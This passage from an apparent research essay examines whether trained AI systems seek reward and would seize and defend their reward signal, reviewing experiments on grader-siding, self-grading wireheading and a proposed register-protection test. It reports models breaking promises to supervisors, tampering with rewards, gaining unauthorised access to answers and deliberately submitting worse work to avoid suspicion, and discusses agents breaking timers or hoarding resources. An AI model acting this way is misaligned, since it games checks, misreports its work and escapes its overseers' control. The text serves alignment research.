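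Competition between the agents would not necessarily be better for people. Redwood Research's Greenblatt lists an industrial race among the cases where slight concern for people would not save them. If two rivals' industries double every year, the one that pauses for a month to protect people ends up about 6% smaller than the other. That loss is far larger than a billionth, and in a close contest the agent could lose its register as a result. Agents that had agreed to share would not face that pressure and could easily wait a month, although an agent that valued only its register would still need to expect some benefit from waiting.

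## Whether trained AI systems want reward in this way

The calculations so far start from an agent that values the future readings of its register. Reinforcement learning might not produce such an agent, and Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it usually won't.

In the most common kind of training, a separate program uses the reward to adjust the system's internal numbers, making whatever the system just did more or less likely. The system itself never receives the reward as an input. Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a button each time the AI puts trash in a bin. The AI is dealing with trash and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its ways of recognising trash and picking it up. If the AI later works out what the button does, and it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing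 so would train it to press buttons and it would then put less trash away.

Training keeps the systems that get the most reward, but Turner argues that this favours anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it favours wanting reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, would seize its reward signal, but doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI.

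A later note limits Turner's essay to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a system directly from the results of its own attempts, without a model of the world. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Quintin Pope, in a comment Turner quotes, thinks even the trash-collecting AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change what it cares about. The AI would then have seized its reward register without caring what number it held, and would put any spare energy into collecting trash.

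### Agents that meet new tasks

Cohen answered this objection on Hear This Idea by suggesting that people set aside the word "reward" for a moment. An agent playing unfamiliar video games has to learn what counts as success from something it observes, such as the score, and it could tamper with the physical channel that carries that observation.

Cohen's other example is a chatbot that has learned to aim for replies like "perfect, that's great". He expects an advanced version to consider every way of receiving those words, including interfering with the microphone's input. In his terms, a system like Turner's AI is so strongly biased towards one goal that it never considers the alternatives, just as the chess program assumes the distal model.

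The two positions are therefore partly about different systems. Turner's account fits a machine with one fixed job, while Cohen's fits an assistant that has to discover what each new user wants. But a system can use an observation as evidence without valuing it. A doctor uses a thermometer to check a patient for fever, and has no wish to make the thermometer read 37°C. A chatbot could likewise treat praise as a sign that the user is satisfied, and care about the user.

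Cohen's experiment with the sheet of paper is meant to rule this out, since an agent that separates the two finds that only the observation affects its reward. That works while the agent still receives rewards and learns from them, but many systems no longer do once people start using them. Cohen acknowledges that some agents don't see reward after training, but expects them to be of limited use for some purposes.

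Turner also points out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care about other things. Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and can test a behaviour only in real lives. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training program with a model of the world could simulate something new like this and prepare the system for it in advance. This is a reason to expect more reward-seeking from future methods that use such models, but Turner's note does not cover those methods.

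### Models that side with the grader

Researchers can already measure whether a trained model cares about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. A model that wants to help its users and one that wants a high score behave identically whenever the score rewards helping. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

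Researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The more the copies' code differed in the direction of what each had learned the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the researchers judged the model to be. They trained the copies on documents because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognise a test.

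They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and came from different stages of one training run. Some of the choices were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to side more with the grader. When the documents set users against company leaders, with no grader involved, the results changed much less.

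Another evaluation tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate check on gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a version of the model Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat shifted far less.

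These experiments show that models seek reward, at least in coding tasks, but not why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. The measure does not distinguish these motives, but they would lead to different behaviour after the model seized its reward signal. A model that wanted approval only to avoid modification would have no reason to keep its register at 1 once nobody could modify it. Højmark and colleagues mention a model seizing the reward process only as an extreme possibility.

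In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the trend. Olmo and o3 were trained differently, so both results could be right.

Whether a system comes to want reward might depend partly on how varied its training was. If 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over ten tasks, a habit that helps with only one task gets about 100 rounds of practice. If they are spread over 1,000 tasks, that habit gets one round, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can help in all of them. Turner allowed in 2022 that thoughts about reward might gain strength from tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets.

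*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives a more general way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. The argument from variety concerns whether a model will seek reward, not how far ahead it will look.

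### Learners that control their own reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one version, each model had direct control of its reward, because the reward was the grade it gave its own answer. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward depended on the answer's true quality.

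When Llama's own grades set its reward, it soon gave its summaries nearly full marks. Its average reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades but still answered about 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly. When the grades had no effect on reward, the models still overrated their summaries, though by less.

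The models controlled the signal, but this is weak evidence that they wanted reward. Each time a model happened to give itself a high grade, training made high grades more likely. As Turner describes, that process would produce the same result in a model with no concept of reward.

Africa and Ting also prove that self-grading earns more reward than honest work in a simple model. If honest work earns at most $r$ per step and the agent can always give itself a reward of 1, self-grading is worth at least $1-r$ more, whatever the discount factor. The proof assumes that self-grading is available in every state, so nothing can take it away and the agent has nothing to protect.

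*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) used a different self-grading setup. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, set a reward from 0 to 9 for each of its answers, but training did not directly reward it for choosing a high number. The 60 runs produced models that behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one began writing that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10". Only some of these runs look like attempts to control the signal, so letting a model set its own reward doesn't reliably turn it into a reward-maximiser.

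#### A button that satisfies every need

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied a reward modelled on hunger. A simulated agent in a small maze had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three needs: to see new places, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent earned extra reward for reducing them. In some runs it could press a button that set all three needs to zero.

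The agents solved the maze in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second maze, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it.

The obvious explanation is that pressing the button paid better than solving the maze, but it didn't. If $D_t$ is the sum of the squares of the needs at step $t$, the agent's extra reward at that step is $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these add up to

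$$D_0 - D_T \leq D_0 = 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75.$$

Pressing the button can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer calculated that in 200 sampled layouts of each maze, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and also solving the maze. The trained agents did not find this plan. They chose among their seven actions almost at random, so the experiment shows agents using control of their reward signal badly and earning less reward as a result.

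Penalizing agents for each press changed the outcome. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, they solved the first maze in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they solved it in every run. Even a perfect agent should still have pressed once under the smaller penalty, but it would also have solved the maze. The penalty needed to get useful work from these learners is therefore weak evidence about what an ideal planner would do.

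#### Hiding the tampering

More capable models have tampered with their scores without having a button to press. Metoyer cites Denison and colleagues, who found that language models trained in environments they could exploit sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

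The last case comes closest to protecting a reward, since the model gave up some accuracy to avoid discovery. But hiding needs no extra energy or materials. None of these experiments shows an agent gathering resources to keep control of its signal. Most couldn't have, because Metoyer's agents could not lose their button and Africa and Ting's models could not lose the power to grade themselves.

### How far ahead the training looks

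The argument for endless protection also needs a very long horizon, and the experiments used short ones. Africa and Ting rewarded each answer separately. Metoyer's agents had an effective horizon of 100 steps, and their episodes lasted at most 640. (An episode is one complete attempt at a task.)

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward in the current episode. It would not need a comet defence unless the episode was very long. Redwood Research also names reward-seeking as the most notable example of an unintended motive that developers could satisfy with few resources.

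A short episode is less reassuring if the agent can prolong it. On Hear This Idea, Cohen described an agent that wants as much reward as possible before a timer goes off in an hour. He warned that if the agent could break the timer within an hour and a half of starting work, a plan to do so might be worthwhile as long as the signal to stop never came. Designers would then have to ask how long it takes to break a clock, which could be far less time than it takes to conquer the world. Breaking the timer would give the agent an open-ended future only if it wants reward until the signal arrives, rather than reward for sixty minutes.

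### A direct test

The other experiments stop once an agent controls its reward, and an experiment on protection could start from that point. The agent would be in a simulated world with no other work to do, and its reward at each step would be the value of a register, already set to 1. Accidents would destroy the register with a probability of 1% per step, after which the agent would get no more reward. Before the accidents begin, the agent could build barriers. Each barrier would halve that probability but take $c$ steps to build, and the register would be set to 0 during those steps.

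With $k$ barriers and a horizon of $H$ steps, the expected total reward is

$$\frac{1-(1-h)^{H-ck}}{h}, \qquad h = \frac{0.01}{2^k}.$$

The table shows how many barriers give the highest total.

| Horizon | Free barriers | One step each | Ten steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | As many as possible | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 steps | As many as possible | 12 | 8 |
| 100,000 steps | As many as possible | 25 | 22 |

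A learner trained in this world might come to build about the numbers of barriers calculated here, because training would reward it for doing so. That would mainly confirm the arithmetic, but it would be a useful first step, since Metoyer's results show that a learner can fail to find the best plan even in a small maze. Testing a model trained on ordinary tasks, such as a late version of o3, would be more informative because it would never have been rewarded for building barriers.

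The experimenters would have to make the model believe that the register held its reward. They could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by putting two identical registers in the world and training two copies of the model on different documents. One copy would learn that its reward came from the first register, and the other that it came from the second. If each copy protected its own register, that would be good evidence that it cared about its future reward. If both protected the same one, or neither, the barriers would have little to do with reward.

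Some of the barriers should be fakes that take just as long to build and do nothing. A model that built those too, knowing they were useless, might just like building things. The experimenters could also replace the accidents with a new danger, such as a flood. A habit learned from earlier tasks might not carry over, but a model that was planning to protect its register should look for a different defence.

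The number of barriers would also roughly show how far ahead the model looks. If each barrier takes one step, the first is worth building only for an agent that looks at least 21 steps ahead. A model that built 12 would be acting as if it looked about 1,000 steps ahead. A model that built none might be short-sighted or might not care about the register. Experimenters could tell which by raising the hazard until even a short-sighted agent should build a barrier if it cared about the register.

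The experiment should also test whether the agent gathers resources, by making barriers require energy that the agent has to collect from a supply it shares with simulated villagers. If taking energy had no drawback and every barrier helped, Cohen and Hutter's argument implies that the agent would leave the villagers nothing. The experimenters could then give the villagers a chance of noticing the loss and attacking the register, or give each barrier a small chance of catching fire. An agent that was protecting its reward should take less energy as those dangers grew, while one that had merely learned to hoard would keep taking as much as before.
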